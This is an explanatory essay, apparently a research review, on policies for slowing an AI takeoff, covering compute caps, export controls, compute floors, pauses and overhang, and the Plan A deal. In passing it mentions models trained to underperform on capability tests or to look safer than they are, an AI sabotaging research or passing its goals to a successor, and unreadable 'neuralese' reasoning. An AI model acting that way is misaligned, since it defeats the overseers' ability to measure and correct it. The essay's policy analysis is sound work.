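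Some of the study's limitations suggest that caps would have more effect than this. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that ideas hold up at scale. The catalogue also excludes post-training, the later phase of training that now includes heavy reinforcement learning, and the leading companies' unpublished methods. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, which would reduce the effect of caps. The count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer, so ruling out half the innovations might slow progress by much more or much less than half.

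The researchers in Barnett's data were people, but in a takeoff AIs would do the research, and they need chips to run. A developer limited to eight H100s could run few AI researchers. If a cap that tight applied to all of a developer's hardware, it would prevent a takeoff run by AI, though people could still find many of the same innovations at their own pace. The study is therefore good evidence that a severe cap would not stop algorithmic progress, but weak evidence that it would not lengthen a takeoff.

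A more realistic cap might leave a developer with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips could repeat the Transformer paper's experiments about 70,000 times a day, so compute would hardly limit small experiments. But the operations used per innovation have grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost no compute. Barnett projects a median of 10^24 operations per innovation by 2028, at which point the same chips could support about three innovations a day. AI researchers with thousands of ideas a day would have to choose which to test, and their rate of progress would depend on how well they chose.

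### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of a total cap, though they apply to only one country, and Chinese buyers get around them by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

Export controls have had a large effect on China's AI chips. In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated its power from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. In November 2026 the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China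 has plenty of electricity, and Cottier and Bye attribute the weakness of Huawei's chips to export controls.

Even so, Chinese compute has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and its compute more than quadrupled in fourteen months. The projection for early 2028 is 141,000, so growth should now slow sharply.

It is harder to determine how this affected the pace of AI progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much total AI compute as China. He estimates that one leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is close to the square-root rule in Gan's calibration. A Chinese company that relied on its own research would then fall nearly six months further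 behind each year.

That hasn't happened. The controls have been in force for four years, but Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the US lead at six to nine months, about what a year to a year and a half of the slower pace would produce. In September, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, reported that the lead was shrinking. If the lead is steady, Chinese labs are improving as fast as US labs with less compute, and if it is shrinking, they are improving faster.

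Part of the explanation is probably that Chinese companies don't rely only on their own research. US agencies have accused six of them of training on American models, according to Osmonbekov, although analysts also credit more efficient methods. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The size of the lead doesn't show how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down and left it less to copy.

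Events in late 2026 show changes in pace more directly. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. A US rule restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers explains little of the original delay, since it took effect only on November 19, but the source expected it to push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. Another developer, Moonshot, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If each release represents the same amount of progress, that would halve its pace. Under Gan's square-root rule, the company would have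 to lose three-quarters of its research compute for its pace to halve.

Anonymous insiders made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect. Chinese developers are also short of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Scarcity has also pushed research toward efficiency, as Barnett expected. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), match models with two to three trillion.

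The evidence suggests that losing compute slows a developer, but a developer with someone to copy can make up much of the loss. The company leading a takeoff would have nobody to copy, so a cap on its compute should slow it more than export controls have slowed Chinese companies. Export controls may even speed up the leader, because they change who gets the chips without reducing the number made. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones after the November rule. The rental price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, though the rule may not have been the only cause.

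### Local limits on data centers

American towns and states have limited data centers because of concerns such as electricity bills, water use and noise, which have little to do with takeoff. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and Tucson's city council rejected a large project called Project Blue the same month. In 2026, legislators in New York and other states proposed statewide moratoriums.

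A limit like this slows AI progress only if it reduces the compute that developers have, and they can usually build somewhere else. After Tucson's vote, Project Blue's developer continued the project in the surrounding county. Chips may also have been scarcer than sites. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, from the think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the buildout in 2026. When chips are scarce, blocking a data center mostly changes where the chips are installed.

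Even a limit that did reduce compute would need to be large to slow a takeoff much. If local restrictions kept a developer's compute 10% below plan throughout a takeoff, then in Gan's calibration research would run about 5% slower and the 18-month takeoff would last less than three weeks longer. A national ban on new data centers could do far more, but only after a delay. At Horinger, buildings have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the shell to full operation. If construction takes that long elsewhere, a ban on new projects starting on the first day of an 18-month takeoff would remove almost no compute before the takeoff ended, because the buildings due to open by then would already be under construction. To lengthen the takeoff, the ban would have to start well before it or also stop work on unfinished sites.

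## Limits on automated AI research

A government could limit how much compute goes to research, or which AI models may do the research, instead of capping chips. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning deliberately slowing the arrival of AI above a given capability level. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the request could cover many policies. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed specific policies in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it wrote in about a week and calls tentative.

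If a government had prepared nothing, the project would start with a temporary pause during which all compute serves customers. The government would then switch to either compute floors or a minimum age for the models used in research, and later to a ceiling on assessed risk. The project wants strict limits in force by roughly the arrival of the Automated Coder. It expects earlier limits to postpone the Automated Coder but lengthen the takeoff by less.

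### Compute floors

The floors would require each frontier company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, compared with the 50% that Gan assumes for a company without rules. Feedback would slow because even very capable AI researchers would have few chips to run on or use for experiments.

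An auditor has to establish what the chips are doing, which the project thinks requires the kind of access a privileged employee has. For compute that counts as customer service, the auditor must also check that the customers are real and that the company gets nothing back that is useful for training. Otherwise the company could have a friendly outside firm generate training data with its models and then buy the data, or it could train on the logs of its customers' conversations. The project would ban both.

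The safety share is harder to check, because most research probably improves safety and capability at once and the company understands it better than any regulator. The project would therefore have auditors check that the work is published, whatever its purpose. A company that did capability research on this compute would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies won't want to use their best code in experiments they have to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The project would start with a floor of about 5%, allow some secrecy (for code that reveals a model's architecture, for example), and raise the floor once the arrangement produced more safety than capability progress.

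### A minimum age for research models

Under the alternative rule, a company could train and sell any model but could not use it for AI research until nine months after its training ended. Progress would still feed back into research, but with a nine-month delay.

Under limits on automated AI research, an auditor has to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as conducting or assisting AI research. According to the project, auditors could learn to do this with some practice. The project favors exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but companies could use each exception to disguise capability work as exempt work. One solution is to allow AI-assisted safety research only within a published safety share.

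Another weakness, raised by commenters on the AI Futures Project's post, is that the end of training is hard to define because companies keep improving models after the main training run. A company could declare a model finished, start the nine-month clock and keep training it under another name. Restarting the clock after every update would prevent this, but it would also keep companies from fixing faults in the models their researchers use.

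Companies normally use new models internally before releasing them. As a side effect, this rule would probably give the public each model first, so society would see what a model can do before it helped build its successors. The delay would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

### Projected effects

The AI Futures Project ran both rules through its model. It assumed that the floors take effect at the Automated Coder milestone and that the published safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would. As expected, the minimum age slowed progress later in the takeoff than the floors did. Gan's equation allows rough estimates of both effects. The table gives the results in months for a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed.

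| Rule from the first day of takeoff | Whole takeoff | Second half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Floors, if safety research adds nothing to capability | 33.1 | 4.0 |
| Floors, with the project's assumed spillover | 28.2 | 3.7 |
| Floors, if all the safety compute really goes to capability | 21.0 | 3.2 |
| Nine-month minimum age | 25.6 | 6.0 |

Mislabeled research could reduce the time the floors add from fifteen months to three. The minimum age adds less time overall than the floors do when research is labeled correctly, but it doubles the time AI takes to cross the upper half of the range.

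Because of this uncertainty, the project proposes that the government measure capability directly and tighten or loosen the floors in response. Companies could try to train their models to do badly on the tests. The project expects auditors to catch this by briefly training the models on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the companies' research for signs that they trained models to do badly.

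### Generation time

The nine-month rule works by lengthening each trip around the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one trip the generation time and argues that it strongly influences how explosive a takeoff can be.

Many models of takeoff treat AI improvement as continuous, with a rate of progress that depends on current capability. A common version is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but researchers use the curve to describe the steep part of a takeoff.

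Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that real improvement comes in steps, since people or AIs must design and train a better model before it can help with the next one. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before it. The times taken by the steps must therefore have a finite sum. For example, if the first step takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into twelve months. But if every step takes at least some minimum time, progress can still accelerate, but capability remains finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

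A mandatory evaluation between generations could create such a minimum. Suppose a law in the halving example keeps each new model out of research until it has been evaluated for a month. The first generation then takes seven months instead of six, and the tenth takes a little over a month instead of less than nine hours. Ten generations take 22 months instead of 12, and each later one takes at least another month.

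The effect of a real evaluation depends on what the company may do in the meantime. If the law requires tests only before public release, the company can put the new model to work on research immediately, and generation time doesn't change. If the law also bars research use until the tests end, the older models can continue the research, so the evaluation works like a shorter version of the nine-month rule. A three-month wait would lengthen Gan's 18-month takeoff by about three and a half months, and would lengthen the second half of the range from 2.9 months to 4.5. To stop the loop completely during each evaluation, the law would have to halt all capability research, which amounts to a series of short pauses.

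Companies could also get around the delay by making fewer but larger jumps between models, since a minimum generation time doesn't limit how much each generation improves. Or they could improve the software around a model, which can take seconds, while a new pretraining method takes months. But Ord expects the fastest improvement loops to run out of gains soon if the model itself stays the same.

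Ord also thinks that generation times would probably hit a practical minimum without any law, so a legal minimum would matter only if it were longer. A takeoff can be dangerous even if the curve of progress never becomes vertical. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Mandatory evaluation would lengthen generation time if it kept new models out of research, but a few weeks of evaluation would do little to slow a takeoff whose generations still took months. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would show a regulator whether generations were still that long.

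### Adaptive speed limits

Floors and minimum ages restrict what goes into research and leave the resulting speed uncertain. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a limit on the technology itself in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Each further increase benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad, and at first nobody knows which it is. Scaling up produces evidence, and so does waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up also risks locking in something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

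The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and possibly much more. Their goals also differ. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. The firm therefore cares more about gains relative to losses than society does, as a company might if other people bore much of the harm. The regulator may tax or restrict the firm based on anything the regulator observes, and wants the policy with the best worst-case result.

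An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap using what it has learned so far, and can raise it over time but never lower it. The firm pays no penalty at or below the cap and an unlimited penalty above it. The best cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the firm knows and whichever convex g describes its preferences. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself. If the firm knows more, its choices can only improve on that path. A firm more willing than society to take risks will stay below the cap only when it has good reason to, and society then gains from its caution too. A second theorem, for a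 technology with a finite number of levels, shows that this is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later, so it doesn't depend on a promise that companies might expect the government to break.

These results are useful for takeoff because they show that a regulator can set a good limit without knowing everything the firm knows. But they assume a single firm with no rivals, a regulator that can observe the level of the technology, and a penalty nobody can escape. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Harm in their model also depends on the level of the technology, not on how fast it advances. A firm well below the cap could therefore legally jump to it in a single period, which is the kind of sudden advance a rule on takeoff would be meant to prevent. Adjusting compute floors in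 response to measured capability would come close to an adaptive speed limit and would make such a jump harder, because the firm would lack the compute for it.

### The risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would directly limit the estimated risk of existential catastrophe. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the probability that a company's operations over a coming period lead to such a catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a ceiling, for example 1% a month. For comparison, the project notes that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A company near the ceiling would have to slow its research or make it safer, perhaps by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved or by choosing less efficient AI designs that people can monitor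 more easily. Research feedback could continue at full speed wherever the company had a strong case that this was safe.

Assessors would need to know far more than compute auditors do. They would have to judge how the company uses AI in its research, whether it has trained its models to look safer than they are, and whether its managers would follow their emergency plans. This leaves more room for gaming. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Even honest monthly estimates may encourage companies to keep near-term risk low and neglect long-term safety research.

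A monthly ceiling on risk also doesn't limit the total risk unless something limits the number of months. The project's 1% comes from an example with three companies, in which regulation lowers the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If three companies each ran a risk of exactly 1% a month, the total risk would reach 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30.

### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

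Governments that fear a foreign rival will also want to limit the delay. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no level of capability by more than twelve months. In his scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

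Whether a rule can keep danger under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research, so the research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to it, and at the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The full-speed takeoff plus the permitted delay leaves 30 months for this work. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no rule could meet both limits.

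That calculation leaves no compute for building the models, so 57% is a minimum and may not be enough. Gan also describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year of the takeoff. By the end of that year, its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for safety research. At 69% productivity, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

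Under this plan, customers receive nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30, so they lose all the value they would have had in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13%, because most of the value comes later, when compute is plentiful and the models are better. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a different plan would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1% and leave the same 8% risk.

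Gan chose the assumed productivity of safety research to match the project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%, rather than measuring it. At that productivity, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger. The plan also relies on lessons from early models still protecting people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless during the takeoff, safety research would have to be about 7% more productive than assumed.

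The plan lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30, but all 12 extra months come at the start. A legislature that waited until the halfway point to act would therefore have no more time than it would without the plan.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Critics of the ceiling can argue that regulators have no way to measure the risk it limits. The 75% probability comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. Assessors who disagreed this much could reach opposite verdicts on the same company. METR's existing risk reports contain no such probabilities. The speed of progress was also in dispute in August. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarks pointed to capability growing faster, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks did not. Ord adds that measurements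 over a limited period can't establish whether an explosion will follow.

Gan's partial reply is that if the risk without rules is below 75%, the danger of each model and the ceiling that fits a one-year delay fall in proportion, while the productivity that safety research needs stays the same. But this works only if the regulator lowers the ceiling to match. A law that fixed it at 1% a month would hardly restrain companies if the assessors put the risk of the whole takeoff at 5%.

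The project agrees that risk assessment needs more preparation than its other rules and may be hard to do well, so it would start with the simpler ones. IFP would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and would encourage companies to move resources to customers, new applications or safety only once those thresholds are crossed. It also asks Congress to give the government's AI testing center at least $84 million a year, because policymakers are poorly equipped to measure these changes. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post added that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access once the findings became damaging. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, and the commenters proposed the same for AI auditors.

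A regulator could also avoid estimating risk by setting compute floors, because auditors would only need to know how companies use their chips and what they publish. Gan compares a ceiling with floors, each set to delay AI by a year if safety research is as productive as assumed. If it is only a quarter as productive, the floors still delay AI by a year and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 60%. The ceiling delays AI by 52 months and raises the probability by 20 points, because the company spends so long running dangerous models while it waits for safety research to catch up. Floors therefore suit a government that needs to know in advance roughly how much time it will have, provided that auditors can stop companies from counting capability research toward the safety share.

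## Pauses and the faster progress that can follow them

While a pause on frontier AI development lasts, it slows progress more than any cap or floor, because capability research stops. But the inputs to that research can keep growing during the pause. Developers may come out of it with far more chips than they had before (a compute overhang). They may also have promising methods that nobody has yet tried in a leading model (a software overhang). Either could make the eventual takeoff shorter than it would have been without the pause.

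### A pause in the takeoff equation

Gan's equation shows how much difference the extra chips could make. Suppose a law halts capability research just before the Automated Coder arrives and lifts the ban P months later. Compute keeps doubling every six months, so research capacity, which grows with its square root, doubles every twelve. Developers therefore start the takeoff with 2^(P/12) times the research capacity they would otherwise have had, and the takeoff lasts

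T = 12 · log₂[1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / 2^(P/12)]

months. With no pause, this gives the usual 18 months. With a twelve-month pause, the fraction inside the brackets falls from 1.83 to 0.91, and the takeoff lasts 11.2 months. All figures in the table are in months.

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the pause | Second half of the capability range | Delay to the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 2.9 | – |
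| 6 | 14.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 43.0 |

A one-year pause postpones the Automated Coder by a year but delays top-expert-dominating AI by only about five months, because developers make up the other seven months during the takeoff. After a five-year pause, the takeoff lasts about a month and its second half about a week. If the law also freezes compute during the pause, developers restart with the chips they had before it, and the takeoff lasts 18 months however long the pause was.

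The five-year result applies the equation beyond the range where it is reliable. It assumes that compute grows about a thousandfold while nobody is allowed to train a better model. It also has the whole takeoff happen in less than the roughly three months it takes to train a single leading model today. The results for pauses of a year or two are more believable.

The equation has no term for a software overhang, but its effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose researchers kept improving algorithms at the threefold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and could apply all the new methods on the day a one-year pause ended. Each chip would then do the work of three. The takeoff would last 7.3 months if chips had also accumulated, and 12.5 months even if the law had frozen compute. Freezing chips is therefore not enough if research on methods continues. Much of that research probably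 could continue, since many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed little compute.

### The argument that pausing backfires

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* made an early version of this argument in February 2023. It considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because an earlier start would leave less of a compute overhang. Later that year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research depends on feedback from working with real models. In her view, a pause would weaken that feedback and then lead to a faster takeoff once the pause ended.

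*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists an overhang among fourteen ways a pause could do harm. Bostrom adds that the world would miss the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could govern it.

Critics have questioned whether progress would return to its old trend after a pause, in posts such as *Cruxes for Overhang* (2023) and *Against "Argument from Overhang Risk"* (2024). One reason for doubt is that companies buy chips partly to train better models. A ban on training would remove that incentive, although customers would still want to use existing models. If compute doubled once during a one-year pause instead of twice, the takeoff afterward would last 14.4 months instead of 11.2. Developers would also need time to turn new chips into better models,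 and investors might hesitate to pay for a training run many times larger than any before.

Evidence from other technologies is thin. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology's progress stopped while its inputs kept improving, then quickly returned to its old trend, and found none. This is only weak evidence against overhang as a general law of technology, because governments have seldom halted a technology while its main input grew as fast as AI chips do now. AI also has research feedback, so a developer that restarts with more chips benefits both from the chips themselves and from sooner having better AI systems to do research.

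In Gan's equation, a pause never makes the takeoff end sooner, even if an overhang builds up. The argument that a pause backfires must therefore also assume that a slow takeoff is better than a late one. Someone who mainly wants years for alignment research before the most powerful systems exist could accept a faster takeoff if it came later, but someone who expects society to learn mostly by watching AI improve could not.

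### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of what it thinks the United States and China should do. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries take control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. They put the chips in data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect, and from the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, add that the two countries stop in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating AI and may stay there indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. If the deal held, the takeoff would last several years.

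Most of the progress under the deal comes from additional compute, while governments deliberately hold back algorithms. This may be safer than holding back compute while algorithms advance. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas a shortage gives them more reason to build smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. But relying on compute also means that the world builds up a compute overhang during the 2030s.

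Tom Davidson objects to this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder stacked around a city to help its people manage an approaching fire. He calculates that if the deal breaks down in 2033, the intelligence explosion will run 25 times faster than it would have in 2030, and if it breaks down in 2040, about 600 times faster.

The calculation starts from the plan's forecasts that the world's compute will grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034. Three years at 0.7 make 2.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of 126, which Davidson rounds to 100. Another year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 bring the total to 4.0, a factor of 10,000. He attributes to the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would then make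 it 25 times faster and four would make it 625 times faster, so the arithmetic is right. The 2040 figure is imprecise, however, because the low and high ends of the forecast for the later years give about 240 and about 1,600.

The factor of five is more doubtful. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the compute would make progress only about three times as fast, so a hundred times the compute would make it ten times as fast. This nearly matches the square-root rule in Gan's calibration. The next table applies each estimate to a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months without the deal.

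| Estimate | Deal fails in 2033 (100 times the compute) | Deal fails in 2040 (10,000 times the compute) |
|---|---|---|
| Five times faster per tenfold increase (Davidson) | 22 days | 21 hours |
| About three times faster per tenfold increase (Kokotajlo) | 55 days | 5 days |
| Gan's equation | 88 days | 10 days |

Gan's equation gives the longest takeoffs because compute would also have grown during an 18-month takeoff without the deal, so the extra chips partly replace growth that would have happened anyway.

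All three estimates treat compute as if it could speed up everything. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take time regardless. If researchers must wait a week to see how an attempt turned out, more chips let them make more attempts but don't shorten the week. If such waiting makes up only 5% of an 18-month takeoff, the takeoff can't last less than 27 days, however much compute has accumulated. Ord's point about generation times leads to the same conclusion, since every new model takes some minimum time to train and test.

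The 600-fold figure is therefore probably too high, but the objection holds even if the true figure is much smaller. Even 88 days is too short for a legislature to pass a law in response to what it sees, and it would have had 18 months in the same takeoff without the deal.

Plan A also builds up a software overhang. Companies may research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the countries in the deal then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. By then, more companies and countries would have enough chips and know-how for a fast takeoff, and each would have a reason to start one first, for fear that another was about to.

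How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is almost certain to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. His objection is strongest if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a software intelligence explosion. The deal could then supply the missing compute and cause the kind of explosion it was meant to prevent. Compute could be a bottleneck in this way if labor and experiments are complements, but nobody yet knows whether they are.

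### Destroying the extra chips

The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem in its plan. If the deal fails, each side destroys the data centers that the other has built since the deal began. The United States puts almost all its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the data centers are in remote places so that either side can destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

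Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this is a fail-safe, and that the plan could go ahead without it at greater risk. If the deal collapses and the fail-safe works, both countries fall back to roughly the compute they had when the deal began. A takeoff after that would start later than one without the deal but last about as long, apart from the effect of any new algorithms.

Davidson doubts it would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation, and the other side would have to act on it, before the takeoff was over. Whether they could do so depends heavily on the disputed speedup. A detection system that takes a week would catch a 55-day takeoff early but would miss a 21-hour one. The violator could also copy its models and research out of the data centers before they were destroyed, and start rebuilding with a lead.

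Davidson worries most that the injured side would choose not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because each country fears the other's retaliation. In this plan, the same fear would discourage a country from destroying its rival's chips, since it would lose its own. The retaliating country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which the violator could otherwise use to rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, those would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to strike without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

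### Freezing hardware first

Davidson's alternative reverses the order: governments would first ban new chip factories and stop adding compute, then let capability rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would be much less built-up capacity for rapid progress. Gan's equation gives a takeoff of 18 months if the deal collapses after a compute freeze, or somewhat less if unused methods have accumulated.

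Forethought acknowledges two serious drawbacks. The first is that developers would have to start with less capable AI and might have to turn earlier to reasoning that humans can't read. The second is that software is easier to steal than hardware, so secret projects could benefit from each advance. Legitimate projects could limit this by choosing algorithms that work only at large scale or run badly on ordinary chips.

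Davidson isn't sure which order is safer, but he prefers to start with a hardware freeze because it is easier to undo. A government that later needs more compute can allow more, although building it takes a while. If the government instead lets hardware grow and then finds it can't enforce its deal, it would have to destroy very expensive data centers and factories in the face of enormous resistance. This is a good argument as long as people expect to learn more about enforcement and alignment in the coming years, whatever the evidence shows.

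Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further. One proposed relying mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and guessed that these could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, including the machines that make the chips, and thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the chain and train leading models again. Inspectors can count chips and factories, but this reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would have to judge a constant stream of small, ambiguous advances.

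A member of the project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that hidden chips become more valuable when everyone else has few. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of data centers, but it might lead the field if those data centers were gone.

### Early and late pauses

If a pause can last only a year or so, Bostrom argues that governments should use it late. Before artificial general intelligence exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final design will look like. Once it exists, they can test the actual system in a controlled setting and use it to help with their work. He expects safety research to progress very fast for weeks to months, then more slowly but still fast for about a year, and then to reach sharply diminishing returns, so a short pause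 at that point would capture most of the benefit. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach this stage sooner.

His case for short pauses also depends on whose interests count. He considers only people alive today, who keep dying of disease and old age while they wait for the medicine that superintelligence might bring. In his simplest model, a society should launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

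(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year, the formula recommends launching at a risk of about 19%. If it cuts the danger by half each year, waiting is more rewarding and the threshold falls to about 3%. Someone who also gives weight to future generations would accept far less risk and wait longer. The claim that safety research becomes more productive once the real system exists doesn't depend on this choice of values.

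Gan favors earlier pauses in most cases. If compute keeps growing, a twelve-month pause on the first day of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds little danger at that stage because the Automated Coder is fairly safe to keep running. After the pause, the developer has more chips and spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. This faster progress reduces risk by about the same amount whenever the pause starts, but waiting is more dangerous with a stronger model. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total risk.

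In this calculation, all of the benefit comes from the faster takeoff that critics of pauses fear. This result depends on the assumption that each step up in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the developer takes it. If rushed steps are more dangerous because nobody has time to test each model, the catch-up could do more harm than good. The calculation also leaves out the time that courts and legislatures need. It illustrates some advantages of a short takeoff, but it is weak evidence that an overhang is safe.

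The case for pausing is stronger if safety research works. Gan models a one-year pause in which the developer moves its research compute to safety work, then resumes its original path at the original speed. In the model, a pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing later does no better under his standard assumptions, because early safety knowledge protects against every model that follows.

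To test Bostrom's idea, Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff. The best time to pause is still the first day. If, instead, half of what researchers learn early becomes useless by the end, the best time moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2, and the remaining risk is 27%, compared with 30% for a pause on the first day. In Gan's model, a late pause is better only if new AI models make research more productive and old lessons also go out of date, and even then the gain is small.

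Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they picture different pauses. Bostrom expects a sudden burst of progress when the real system arrives, possibly much larger than Gan's gradual tripling. He also assumes developers will study the system under tight control before releasing it widely, while Gan assumes that merely holding a powerful model is very dangerous. Whether a late pause helps depends heavily on how well developers can contain the model they are studying.

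### Which pauses lengthen a takeoff

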